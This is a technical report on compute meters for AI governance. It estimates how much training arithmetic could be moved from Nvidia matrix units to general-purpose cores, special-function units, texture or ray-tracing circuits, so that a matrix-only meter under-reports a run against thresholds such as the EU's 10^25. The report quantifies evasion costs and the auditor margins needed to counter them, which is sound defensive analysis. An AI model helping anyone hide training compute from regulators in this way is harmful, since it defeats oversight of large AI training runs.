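
US export controls have led Nvidia to sell data center chips with much weaker matrix units. The best known is the H20, a chip of the H100's generation made for the Chinese market. Trade reports usually put it at about 148 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix work and 44 trillion for 32-bit work on the general-purpose cores, so r would be about 3.4. Those two figures need checking against an Nvidia datasheet, but the export rule also suggests a low ratio. It restricted any data center chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, which is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the numbers'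 width in bits. At 16 bits, a chip had to stay below 300 trillion FLOP/s, less than a third of the H100's rate.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That can't be right for matrix throughput, because a chip that fast would have been far over the limit. The paper has stronger evidence that developers train large models on H20s. The Chinese company Tencent stated in the published files of Hunyuan-Large, a language model it released in November 2024, that it had trained the model on H20s.

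On an H20, where r is 3.4, the general-purpose cores can do about 30% as much arithmetic as the matrix units, compared with 7% on an H100 and 3% on a GB200. A 30-day training run on H20s would take about 100 days on the general-purpose cores at the same utilization, and a meter that covers only the matrix units would record almost none of it. Many developers would accept that delay to stay under a treaty limit. Under an international agreement, working meters would also matter most in Chinese data centers, so a meter for H20s should cover the general-purpose cores from the start.

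How much this matters depends on export policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recently proposed changes to the US rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If Chinese companies can buy chips with full-strength matrix units, they will have less reason to build clusters of H20s, though existing H20s will keep working.

Consumer cards may have an even smaller gap. Specification lists usually give the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, about 83 trillion FLOP/s on its general-purpose cores. They give its matrix units about 165 trillion with FP16 inputs and FP32 running totals, the usual combination in training, so r is only about 2. A run that used the matrix units at less than half their peak might lose almost no speed by moving to the general-purpose cores.

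These cards are awkward for large runs, mainly because Nvidia's software stops them from exchanging data directly. Gupta and colleagues note that the restriction is in the driver, not the hardware, and that Tiny Corp, an American startup, released a modified driver in June 2024 that removes it for the RTX 4090. They also cite reports that Chinese companies use RTX 3090s and 4090s for AI work. A rule that required meters only in data center chips would miss such clusters, however well the meters covered those chips' execution units.

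### Measured speedups

Peak ratios apply only when the hardware never has to wait. To measure the speedup from matrix units in practice, Hanindhito and John trained four image-recognition networks on an H100. They trained each network once with FP32 arithmetic on the general-purpose cores, once with TF32 on the matrix units, and once with a mixture that included FP16. On average, training was 1.91 times as fast with TF32 as with FP32, and 2.42 times as fast with the FP16 mixture, both far below the peak ratios.

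To run training on the general-purpose cores, the experimenters had to switch off a default in Nvidia's libraries that converts FP32 work to TF32 and sends it to the matrix units. Ordinary software is therefore unlikely to bypass the matrix units by accident. If a meter on an H100 showed a large amount of training arithmetic on the general-purpose cores, an auditor could reasonably suspect that someone had put it there deliberately.

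The same study timed individual calculations. The table shows the average speedup from running them in FP16 on the matrix units instead of in FP32 on the general-purpose cores.

| Workload on an H100 | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition networks | 2.42 |
| Training graph networks | 1.03 |
| Matrix times matrix | 9.14 |
| Matrix times vector | 8.96 |
| Convolution, the main operation in the image networks | 6.99 |
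| Adding two lists of numbers | 0.25 |

For matrix products, the speedup peaked at 11.89 with matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, then fell to 7.20 with matrices of 32,768 because the larger matrices used the chip's fast internal memory less efficiently. Simple addition ran four times slower on the matrix units because it required multiplying by an identity matrix first.

The training figures and the matrix-product figures differ so much because matrix units speed up only part of a training step. If convolutions alone accounted for the overall speedup of 2.42, they would have taken only about a quarter of the training time once they ran on the matrix units. Loading images and moving data would have taken much of the rest. Graph networks hardly gained because they perform about a tenth as much arithmetic per byte as the image networks, so memory limits their speed whichever unit does the arithmetic.

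The 2.42 figure is still not a good estimate for a language model, which spends much more of its time on matrix products. Ivanov and colleagues found that matrix products took 61% of a BERT layer's running time on a V100. If those products ran eight times slower, in line with that chip's peak ratio, and everything else took as long as before, the layer would take 0.61 × 8 + 0.39 = 5.3 times as long.

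Part of the FP16 speedup came from moving less data, because 16-bit numbers need half as much memory traffic as 32-bit ones. A developer could store numbers in 16 bits, multiply them on FP32 cores, and keep some of that benefit, so the measured speedups likely overstate how much rerouting would slow training.

More recent tests compare number formats within the matrix units, and they also show smaller speedups than the peak rates imply. For large matrices on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that BF16 was 1.78 times as fast as TF32, FP8 3.27 times and FP4 6.10 times, compared with 2, 4 and 8 times at peak rates. Part of the shortfall comes from the scaling factors that FP8 and FP4 matrices carry. If TF32 on the matrix units and FP32 on the general-purpose cores reach the same share of their peaks, FP4's speed advantage over the general-purpose cores is closer to 100 times than 128. A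 developer whose model trains well in FP4 would still lose far more speed by moving training to those cores than one who needs BF16.

### Why utilization changes the gap

Suppose a training step on an H100 takes four seconds and the matrix units are busy for one of them, which matches the 25% average utilization across the 608 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied. For the other three seconds, the chip is waiting for memory or the network, or doing other work. On the general-purpose cores, the one second of matrix arithmetic would take 14.8 seconds. The whole step would then take between 14.8 seconds (3.7 times as long), if all the other activity can overlap with the arithmetic, and 17.8 seconds (about 4.5 times as long), if none of it can.

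With U for the original utilization, the slowdown lies between

r × U and r × U + (1 − U),

provided that the general-purpose cores run at full speed whenever they have work. At 50% utilization, the range for an H100 is 7.4 to 7.9. An inefficient run therefore loses less by moving than an efficient one. That is unfortunate for a matrix-only meter, since many ordinary runs are inefficient.

The general-purpose cores can run matrix products at fairly close to their full speed. Hanindhito and John found that FP32 products of matrices with at least 2,048 rows and columns nearly reached the measured ceiling of 64 trillion FLOP/s. These cores do arithmetic slowly enough that memory can deliver the next numbers in time.

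Power limits also narrow the gap. In the long matrix multiplication that Pedersen and colleagues monitored, the H100's clock averaged only 1,352 MHz. At that speed the matrix units can't exceed about 731 trillion FLOP/s. That is 11.4 times the 64 trillion that Hanindhito and John measured for the general-purpose cores, close to their best measured speedup of 11.89 for a product of two matrices. The two results come from different machines and somewhat different tests, so the close match is partly luck. Still, for large matrix products on an H100, a ratio of 11 or 12 is more realistic than 15.

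Other effects would increase the slowdown. FP32 numbers take up twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, so a developer who stored numbers in FP32 would need more chips or have to move more data. The general-purpose cores also already handle other work, including activation functions and parameter updates, which would compete with the rerouted products for the same circuits.

Software can matter just as much. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* reports that a 70-billion-parameter language model on eight B200s ran up to 38% faster in BF16 than in FP16, even though the matrix units handle both formats at the same rate. The difference disappeared on a single GPU. The study concludes that the FP16 software had selected a less efficient routine for communication or for attention. The test measured text generation, but inefficient routines can slow training too. Nvidia and others have spent years tuning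 such routines for matrix units, and a developer who moved to general-purpose cores would have to replace some of them. If the replacements reached only the same utilization as the originals, training would be slower by the full factor of 14.8.

### Energy per operation

Matrix units save energy mainly by doing more operations per instruction. Before any core can multiply, the chip has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally's 2019 talk puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, whatever the instruction does. The energy per operation is this overhead plus his figure for the instruction's arithmetic, divided by the number of operations in the instruction.

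| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | With overhead | Per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 multiply-add on a general-purpose core | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| FP16 matrix instruction | 128 | 130 pJ | 160 pJ | 1.25 pJ |
| INT8 matrix instruction | 1,024 | 230 pJ | 260 pJ | 0.25 pJ |

Overhead accounts for 95% of the energy used by an ordinary FP16 multiply-add, but only 19% of that used by a matrix instruction. Per operation, the ordinary instruction uses about 12.6 times as much energy. For FP32, Dally lists 3.7 pJ for a multiplication and 0.9 pJ for an addition. With overhead, that comes to 17.3 pJ per operation, nearly 14 times as much as the matrix instruction. Packing two FP16 multiply-adds into one ordinary instruction would reduce the energy to about 8 pJ per operation.

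Nvidia has since revised the table, which now gives 110 pJ for the FP16 matrix instruction (Dally 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*; Dally 2024, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*). That lowers the matrix figure to 1.1 pJ per operation and raises the FP16 ratio to about 14. In both talks, Dally puts the overhead at 22% of the arithmetic. Dividing 30 by 110 gives 27%, as a Stanford (2024) course reports, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

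The bigger problem is that all of these figures describe a 45-nanometer manufacturing process, several generations older than the H100's. An H100 board, including its memory, draws up to 700 watts, or only 0.7 pJ per operation at the matrix units' peak rate. Matrix units have also kept improving. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The H800's matrix instructions did 1.60 times as much work per joule as the A100's and 1.69 times as much as the RTX 4090's. The ratio between ordinary and matrix instructions is a safer guide to current chips than the picojoule figures, but it is still approximate.

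Memory access narrows the energy gap, as it does the time gap. In Dally's figures, reading one 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 pJ, as much as 37 operations on an FP32 core or about 500 on a matrix unit. Moving the work to general-purpose cores doesn't change how many numbers a well-written program has to read, so the energy used for those reads stays about the same.

The energy ratio of about 14 is close to the H100's throughput ratio of 14.8. The general-purpose cores use about 14 times as much energy per operation but run at about a fifteenth of the speed, so an H100 running flat out on them would draw about as much power as one running flat out on its matrix units. This helps an auditor who compares the meter with power consumption, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. If a chip drew close to 700 watts for weeks while its matrix counter barely moved, that would be hard to explain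 as an ordinary inefficient training job, although the chip could be running a scientific simulation.

A training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days on the matrix units at 50% utilization. On the general-purpose cores, it would take about 170 days if they ran at full speed and 350 days at 50% utilization. At 700 watts per GPU, energy use would rise from 3.9 gigawatt-hours to between 29 and 58 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill would rise from $0.3 million to between $2.3 million and $4.7 million. Chip time would cost far more, rising from $11 million to between $83 million and $166 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. To finish in 23 days using the general-purpose cores, the developer would need between 74,000 and 148,000 H100s.

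## How much work could leave the matrix units at little cost?

A developer whose training run is just above a compute threshold needs to hide only a small part of it to appear below the threshold. If a run takes 1.05 × 10^25 operations, moving 5% of them to the general-purpose cores brings the reading of a meter that covers only the matrix units below the EU's threshold of 10^25. On an H100, the move could add no time or make the run about 70% longer, depending on whether the two kinds of unit can work at the same time.

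### The cost of moving a share of the arithmetic

Let f be the share of the arithmetic that moves and r the throughput ratio, and suppose that both kinds of unit reach the same fraction of their peaks. Take the original run time as 1. The matrix units then finish their remaining work in 1 − f. The general-purpose cores would need a time of r for the whole run, so they need f × r for their share. If both work at once, the run lasts as long as the slower side:

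run time = the larger of (1 − f) and f × r.

If they have to take turns, the times add up:

run time = (1 − f) + f × r.

The table gives the run time as a multiple of the original, first with both working at once and then taking turns.

| Share moved | r = 15 | r = 7.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 / 1.70 | 0.95 / 1.32 | 0.95 / 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.50 / 2.40 | 0.90 / 1.64 | 0.90 / 1.10 |
| 25% | 3.75 / 4.50 | 1.85 / 2.60 | 0.75 / 1.25 |
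| 50% | 7.50 / 8.00 | 3.70 / 4.20 | 1.00 / 1.50 |
| 100% | 15 / 15 | 7.4 / 7.4 | 2 / 2 |

With perfect overlap, a developer can move 1/r of the work without losing any time. That is about 7% for r = 15, 14% for r = 7.4 and 50% for r = 2. Without overlap, moving any work lengthens the run. At r = 15, moving one-fifteenth of the work nearly doubles the run time, because the slow cores take as long to do that fifteenth as the matrix units would take to do all of the work. The two formulas give similar run times for large shares, so overlap matters most to a developer who is only slightly over the limit and needs to move only a small share.

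Moving a little less than 1/r of the work would even speed up the run. At f = 1/(r + 1), the matrix units and the other units finish together, and throughput rises by 1/r, or nearly 7% on an H100. Programmers therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to try this, and some have.

### Kernels that use both kinds of unit

The closest test of the formula is a simulation in *Improving GPU Throughput through Parallel Execution Using Tensor Cores and CUDA Cores* (Ho, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The simulated GPU had a modified scheduler that could translate one matrix instruction in nine into 128 ordinary multiply-add instructions. A matrix instruction took 64 cycles and its replacement took 512, so r was 8. The matrix units could execute eight instructions while the general-purpose cores handled the ninth, for an ideal throughput gain of 12.5%.

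The average gain was 4.5% on a simulated Titan V and 7.3% on an RTX 2060. The load/store units were the bottleneck because they supplied data to both kinds of unit. Adding a second load/store unit raised the total gain on the Titan V to 21%, but the extra unit alone produced 12.75%, and sending work to the idle cores added only about 7.5%. Even without the second unit, a chip with r = 8 could move up to 11% of its matrix work and finish slightly sooner. The method needed hardware changes, though, and the matrices had at most 2,048 rows and columns.

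*Tacker* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2022) combined pairs of kernels, the small programs a GPU runs one after another, on real GPUs, mainly an RTX 2080 Ti. In each pair, half the threads used the matrix units and half used the general-purpose cores. When the general-purpose half worked only on numbers already in its registers, the two halves overlapped almost perfectly. Two kernels that each took one unit of time finished together in 1.03, while two kernels of the same kind took 2.

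The overlap mostly disappeared with realistic programs. When Zhao and colleagues combined a matrix product with kernels from a standard benchmark collection, most pairs took about as long as running the two kernels one after the other, because they competed for thread slots, caches and shared memory (the fast memory inside each multiprocessor). Careful tuning recovered some of the benefit. The finished system ran background jobs alongside time-critical image recognition and completed on average 18.6% more background work than an earlier scheduler, and at most 41.1% more.

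The tuned kernels also behaved much as the formula predicts. In one pair, the team kept the matrix work fixed and gradually added work for the general-purpose cores. Total time rose slowly until both kinds of work finished at the same time. After that, each extra second of general-purpose work added a second to the total. With perfect overlap, total time would have stayed constant at first, but it rose because the two kinds of work competed for memory.

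*BiLoCo* (Jin, IslamBouli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent kernel that runs extra arithmetic alongside 4-bit matrix products on a B300. This arithmetic repairs errors caused by compressing a trained language model's weights to 4 bits. It consists of additions and subtractions, which suit the general-purpose cores. At the largest setting, a 5,120 × 5,120 layer needs about 5.2 million of them per token, a tenth of the 52 million operations in the layer's matrix product.

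This extra tenth made the kernel 11% slower for one token at a time and 3.3 times as slow for 32 tokens. The matrix product took the same time for both, because the chip spent most of that time reading weights from memory. But the additions grew with the number of tokens until the kernel had to do them before the matrix product instead of alongside it. The small batch also left many multiprocessors without any matrix work, so they could do part of the repair. Training handles thousands of tokens at once and leaves few multiprocessors idle, so it offers much less of this spare capacity.

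Commercial practice also suggests that it is hard to get extra throughput by moving matrix work to the idle cores. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) redesigned matrix kernels to move less data and beat the best routines in Nvidia's library by 4.9% on a B200 and 6.6% on an H100 NVL, a lower-power version of the H100. If the idle cores offered an easy 7%, engineers who do this much work for about 5% would presumably already be using them.

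### Resources that both kinds of unit need

Instruction issue may be a tighter limit on an H100 than on the older chips in these experiments. According to Ho and colleagues, each of the V100's schedulers handles one instruction per cycle. Each H100 scheduler serves 32 general-purpose cores, and each instruction occupies all 32. If the H100 has the same limit, its cores therefore reach their peak only when every scheduler issues a multiply-add every cycle. Loads and address calculations take some of those issue slots. If they took a fifth, r would rise from 14.8 to 18.5 and the free share would fall from 6.8% to 5.4%. The V100 and RTX 2080 Ti have half as many 32-bit cores per multiprocessor as the H100, so keeping those cores busy uses only half the slots.

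Registers are another shared resource. *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018) inferred from measurements on a Titan V that the matrix units probably read their inputs through the register connections of the integer and 32-bit cores. The near-perfect overlap that Zhao and colleagues measured suggests that sharing these connections isn't a serious obstacle by itself. Register space is more of a problem on the H100, because the running totals of a matrix product sit in the same registers that a second product on the general-purpose cores would need. The B200 has a separate memory for those totals.

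Shared memory has become scarcer relative to matrix throughput. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) designed new attention kernels, *FlashAttention-4*, because Nvidia had doubled the speed of its matrix units without speeding up the rest of the chip to match. According to the project's page, matrix throughput rose from 1 quadrillion FLOP/s on the H100 to 2.25 quadrillion on the B200, while shared-memory bandwidth stayed the same. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that a block of work in the backward pass of attention needs 2,560 cycles of matrix arithmetic but 2,688 cycles of shared-memory traffic. Storing some intermediate results in 16 bits reduces the traffic to 2,432 cycles, which still leaves the shared memory idle only about 5% of the time.

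The general-purpose cores are also busy during attention. FlashAttention-3, an earlier kernel for the H100, runs the softmax on them and on the special-function units while the matrix units work on another block. *Sim-FA* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one form of this overlap needs extra registers, which prevents the kernel from using larger blocks. On the B200, the special-function units can't keep up, so kernels such as *FLAMIA* (2026) calculate some of the exponentials with multiply-adds on the general-purpose cores. The general-purpose cores have more spare capacity in the linear layers, where Ho and colleagues' unmodified simulations showed them almost entirely idle.

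### The power cap

The power limit may prevent work from moving to other units without slowing the chip, even where everything else allows it. Large matrix products already run at that limit, so their run time is roughly the energy they require divided by the limit, as Liu and colleagues explain. In one test, their kernel needed 0.6% more clock cycles than Nvidia's best routine but used 5.6% less energy, and it finished 5.2% sooner. Work that fits into otherwise idle cycles therefore still slows the chip, because it uses energy.

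Each moved operation uses roughly 14 times the energy, so moving one-fifteenth of a run would raise the energy used for arithmetic to 14/15 + 14/15, or 1.87 times the original. Moving data took about 18% of the chip's energy in the standard B200 kernel that Liu and colleagues measured. If that part stayed the same, total energy and run time would both rise about 1.7-fold. The true figure is probably lower, because a slower clock allows a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. But it is much closer to the 1.93 of the formula for taking turns than to the 1.00 of perfect overlap.

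Another measurement also suggests that general-purpose arithmetic uses a lot of power. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a GPU running GPT-3 XL, a small language model, peaked at 1.2 times its rated power with 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores. With the matrix units, the peak fell to the rated power.

The near-perfect overlap in *Tacker* is hard to reconcile with this. Zhao and colleagues report that a matrix kernel alone brought both of their GPUs to the power limit, yet adding general-purpose work increased the running time by only 3%. Their kernels may have finished before the chip slowed down. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 exceeds its power limit and runs 13% to 21% faster for the first few hundred milliseconds under load. A training run lasts for weeks, so its speed depends on the steady state.

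The formula for taking turns is therefore more realistic for an efficient run on a current data center chip. A developer who moved 5% of the arithmetic off the matrix units on an H100 should expect the run to take noticeably longer, by up to 70%. Power readings would be of little use for detecting the move, because the chips would be near their power limit both before and after it.

Inefficient runs have more room to move work off the matrix units. Liu and colleagues note that kernels with low matrix utilization rarely reach the power limit. Low utilization also leaves the matrix units idle for part of the time. In the earlier example of a four-second step on an H100, the matrix units are busy for one second. General-purpose cores running for all four seconds could do 4 ÷ 14.8, or 27%, of the step's matrix arithmetic. Running only while the matrix units were idle, they could do about 22%.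 In practice they would do less, because a chip waiting for data from other chips often has nothing to calculate on any unit. Still, the overlap formula's 7% is not a safe upper limit for a badly tuned run.

### How large a margin a matrix-only reading needs

A meter designer should assume perfect overlap anyway, because the meter has to remain reliable as kernels improve. If the developer will accept a run T times as long, the hidden share can reach T/r, and the auditor must increase the reading by a fraction T/(r − T) to recover the true total. On an H100 with r = 15, the increase is 1/14, or 7%, with no delay (T = 1), and 2/13, or 15%, if the run takes twice as long.

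No fixed percentage added to the reading is enough if the developer is willing to wait indefinitely, because as T approaches r, nearly all of the work moves off the matrix units and the reading approaches zero. An auditor who knows how many chips ran and for how long can instead add the most work the general-purpose cores could have done in that time. For an H100 this is 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour. The sum is an upper limit on the total work of both kinds of unit, however the developer divided it.

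The last column of the table gives the size of that addition when the matrix units run at 25% utilization, the average that Pedersen and colleagues found.

| Chip and arithmetic on the general-purpose cores | r | Addition to the reading, no delay | Addition, run twice as long | Addition for full unmetered capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 32-bit | 32 | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| H100, 32-bit | 15 | 7% | 15% | 27% |
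| H100, packed 16-bit | 7.4 | 16% | 37% | 54% |
| A100, packed 16-bit | 4 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| H20, 32-bit | 3.4 | 42% | 143% | 118% |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 2 | 100% | No limit | 200% |

The GB200's no-delay margin is about as large as the overcount from padding in ordinary matrix products, so a matrix-only meter could work on that chip, at least for 16-bit training. It could also work on an H100 if regulators accept a margin of about 15% and developers are in a hurry.

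The full ceiling is safer but harder on honest developers. An honest run of 8 × 10^24 operations on H100s at 25% utilization would have a ceiling of 1.02 × 10^25, which is enough to cross the EU threshold. The ceiling would add proportionally more to less efficient runs. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, the jobs on 5,888 GPUs had a reported utilization of only 13.6%, so it would add about 50% to their totals, or 100% if the auditor allowed for packed arithmetic.

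Some legitimate workloads barely register on a matrix-only meter. *Performance Analysis and Optimization of 3D Generative Diffusion Models across GPU Architectures* (2026) profiled Med-DDPM, a model that generates three-dimensional medical images, on the H100 and A100. Matrix unit utilization was about 1.4%, because the software ran most of the arithmetic as ordinary 32-bit convolutions. Software therefore sometimes bypasses the matrix units without anyone intending it, though library defaults usually prevent this. A percentage margin on such a reading would be useless, and an auditor couldn't treat the low reading as proof of evasion.

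On the H20 and RTX 4090, no reasonable error margin would cover the work that could leave the matrix units. With perfect overlap, an H20 could do 29% of a run on its general-purpose cores without delay, which would use up almost all of the 30% error that the European Commission allows. If those cores can double their rate with packed 16-bit arithmetic, r falls to about 1.7 and the share rises to 59%. An RTX 4090 could do half of a run on its general-purpose cores without delay, or all of it in twice the time. The A100 is a borderline case because its packed arithmetic is fast enough to handle a quarter of a run but loses precision in long sums. Meters for all three chips need to count work on the general-purpose cores directly.

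## Could special-function and fixed-function units carry training arithmetic?

The general-purpose cores are the only other part of an Nvidia GPU that could take over much of the matrix units' work. The special-function units are about 250 times slower than the matrix units on a B200, and the circuits that move data and draw graphics can do only a few fixed kinds of arithmetic. But programmers already shift small amounts of work between these units to speed up training, which affects what an auditor can infer from the counts.

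### Multiplying with logarithms

A special-function unit takes one number and returns a function of it, such as its exponential, logarithm or reciprocal. It can't multiply two numbers directly, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition, as on a slide rule:

a × b = 2^(log₂ a + log₂ b).

For 8 × 4, the base-2 logarithms are 3 and 2, their sum is 5, and 2^5 is 32. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a program would have to track signs separately.

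In a matrix product, the chip would need relatively few logarithms, because it could calculate each entry's logarithm once and reuse it thousands of times. But it would need a separate exponential for every multiplication, because each entry of the result is a sum of products, and the chip can add the products only after converting them back to ordinary numbers.

Zadouri and colleagues report that the special-function units in one B200 multiprocessor perform 16 operations per cycle, the same as on the H100. The matrix units perform 8,192 BF16 operations per cycle, or 4,096 multiply-accumulates, which is 256 times as many. In the earlier example, passing 4,096 tokens through an 8,192 × 8,192 layer takes about 275 billion multiplications. A B200's matrix units would need 0.22 milliseconds for these at peak speed, while its special-function units would need 55 milliseconds at the 5 trillion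 exponentials per second that NVIDIA lists for Blackwell. At the same utilization, a training run that takes three weeks on the matrix units would take more than 14 years on the special-function units. Packing two 16-bit numbers together doesn't help. In an NVIDIA benchmark, the GB200 calculated about 4.9 trillion exponentials per second either way.

The method wouldn't reduce the general-purpose cores' work either. For each product, they would need one instruction to add the two logarithms and another to add the product to a running total, while a single multiply-add instruction could compute the product and add it to the total. A developer would always do better to use the general-purpose cores directly. A meter that counted floating-point operations on those cores would record two per product either way.

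A less accurate version of the trick needs no special-function unit. *FLAMIA* relies on the bits of a positive floating-point number, read as an integer, rising almost linearly with the number's logarithm. Adding two numbers' bit patterns as integers, with a fixed correction, therefore approximately multiplies the numbers. For 1.5 × 1.25, this gives 1.75 instead of 1.875, an error of about 7%. *FLAMIA* uses the idea only for exponentials, and only when running a trained model. There is little reason to multiply this way on a GPU, because an integer addition is no faster than a true multiply-add. But a meter that ignored integer instructions on the general-purpose cores would miss these multiplications.

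### FlashAttention-4

Attention computes exponentials between two matrix products. The first product gives a score for each pair of tokens, the exponentials help convert those scores into proportions, and the second product uses the proportions to combine information from different tokens. A kernel processes the scores in square tiles. For a tile of 128 × 128 scores, with 128 numbers representing each token, the two matrix products take about 8.4 million operations. The same tile needs 16,384 exponentials, or 0.2% as many.

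The table shows the time each part takes in one multiprocessor at peak rates, with 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Two matrix products | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| B200 | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| B300 | 1,024 cycles | 512 cycles |

On an H100, the exponentials for one tile can finish well before the matrix products for another, but on a B200 the two take equally long, so any imperfect overlap leaves the matrix units idle.

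FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues released as a paper in March 2026, calculates some of the exponentials on the general-purpose cores instead. To find 2^2.5, for example, it splits the exponent into a whole part, 2, and a fraction, 0.5. Multiplying by 2^2 only requires changing the exponent bits of the result, which integer instructions can do. A polynomial handles the fraction f:

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³.

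At f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, and multiplying by 4 gives 5.656, compared with the true value of 5.657. The polynomial's largest relative error is 0.009%. This is about 600 times that of the special-function unit, but rounding the result to BF16 introduces errors of up to 0.4%.

The polynomial takes three multiply-adds, and the whole procedure takes about nine instructions. If the 128 general-purpose cores in a multiprocessor did nothing else, they could calculate about 14 exponentials per cycle, nearly as many as the special-function units. But the cores are also needed for other work, and the polynomials need extra registers. FlashAttention-4 uses polynomials for only 10% to 25% of the exponentials and leaves the rest to the special-function units.

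These polynomials run on the general-purpose cores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly places them on the matrix units. In their summary, Zadouri and colleagues describe using multiply-add units "that would otherwise be underutilized". *MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026), which adopts the same technique, identifies those units as the general-purpose cores. A meter that covers only the matrix units therefore misses the polynomials.

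On a B200, FlashAttention-4's forward pass ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of deep learning routines, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The polynomials account for only part of these gains, since the new kernel also skips unnecessary rescaling and divides the work among multiprocessors more evenly. Newer versions of cuDNN include many of the same techniques and are about as fast, so some developers may be using polynomial exponentials without knowing it.

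The change barely affects a training total. Replacing a quarter of the exponentials with about ten floating-point operations each would raise attention's operation count by about 0.5%. Under a literal reading of the EU's definition, the legal total would depend slightly on which kernel the developer chose.

FlashAttention-4 is also weak evidence that developers could move matrix products to a different unit. It moved exponentials to a unit of similar speed with spare capacity, but matrix products would have to move to a much slower unit.

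### The best split changes with each chip

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* goes further and moves every exponential off the special-function units when each token can attend to all the others. This and several other changes made the forward pass 13% faster than FlashAttention-4's on a B200. The kernel still uses the special-function units for most language models, in which tokens can't attend to later ones.

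*Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026) applied the same approach to sigmoid, tanh and SiLU, nonlinear functions that models apply to one number at a time. In four tests on GB200s, complete training steps ran between 0.3% and 8.0% faster. Hu also trained models with and without the polynomials on about 100 billion tokens each. The polynomial versions finished with a training loss between 0.107 lower and 0.079 higher. Each test had only one pair of runs, so it is hard to tell whether the approximations or chance caused these differences.

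Some work moves to the matrix units instead. Attention with 4-bit numbers needs a correction to stay accurate, and earlier kernels added it to each score separately, which took 18.6% to 22.7% of the running time in tests by Deng and colleagues. They rewrote the correction as a small extra matrix product, which added about 2%. Their kernel runs trained models, but it shows that the fastest place to run an operation depends on which units are already busy.

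The B300 doubled the exponential rate to 32 per cycle in each multiprocessor, which made it less useful to calculate exponentials with polynomials. In *FLAMIA*, a set of attention kernels from the Russian company Yandex, the fully 8-bit kernel ran 17% to 33% faster on the B300 with polynomials turned off. For each chip and number format, the developers now choose what share of exponentials to calculate with polynomials. The forward and backward passes of training have to calculate exponentials the same way, because a mismatch can make training unstable.

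Rubin will probably change the best split again. According to Hu, it doubles Blackwell's matrix throughput per clock cycle and its rate of 32-bit exponentials, and quadruples its rate of 16-bit exponentials. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia sped up the exponentials to keep pace with the matrix units. The exponentials may still be too slow to keep up in 4-bit attention, since Nvidia rates Rubin at up to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, five times the Blackwell figure.

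All of these changes have ordinary commercial motives. An auditor could detect the rerouting of a large share of the matrix products by checking whether the general-purpose cores did more work than usual for a given amount of matrix arithmetic. A small rise would be weak evidence of rerouting, because the usual amount of work would depend on the chip, the number format and the cuDNN version.

### Reductions, textures and ray tracing

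Some hardware now does arithmetic while moving data. Softmax needs the largest score in each row, and on the B300 the circuit that loads scores from the matrix units' own memory can find it as it loads them. This made one of *FLAMIA*'s 4-bit kernels 18% to 20% faster. The circuit only compares numbers, so it couldn't compute a matrix product. Each score needs one comparison and 512 matrix operations.

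Additions can also happen in the shared cache. In the backward pass of attention, each multiprocessor handles some of the tokens and calculates only part of each gradient. The kernel sends these parts toward memory with an instruction to add them to the value already there. The tensor memory accelerator, a copy engine, can do this too. *FLAMIA* puts the rate near 6 terabytes per second, or about 1.5 trillion 32-bit additions per second, which is 0.06% of a B200's peak matrix rate. These circuits can't multiply, and their additions come to less than 0.1% of the matrix operations in the same backward pass.

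The number format can vary here too. For some inputs, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* converts gradients to integers and packs two into each 32-bit word, so one integer addition updates both. A counter of floating-point additions would miss these integer additions.

Texture units can at least multiply, because they blend four values into an average weighted by each value's distance from a chosen point. Nvidia's recent multiprocessors usually have four texture units, and each can return about one blended sample per cycle. A sample can have four color channels, and blending each channel takes four multiplications and three additions. A rough estimate is therefore 112 operations per cycle for each multiprocessor, or just over 1% of a B200's matrix rate.

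Training could use only a fraction of that. The four weights all follow from two coordinates, so a program can't choose them independently. The hardware also keeps only 8 bits of each coordinate's fractional part, and the general-purpose cores would have to add up the results.

Ray-tracing cores test whether a ray of light hits a box or triangle in a three-dimensional scene. The H100 and B200 have none, but consumer cards do. Specification lists rate the RTX 4090's ray-tracing cores at about 191 trillion operations per second, more than the 165 trillion its matrix units reach in ordinary training arithmetic. Omitting these cores from a meter is less serious than their speed implies, because they perform fixed geometric tests and a program receives only the outcome, such as how far the ray traveled before it hit something.

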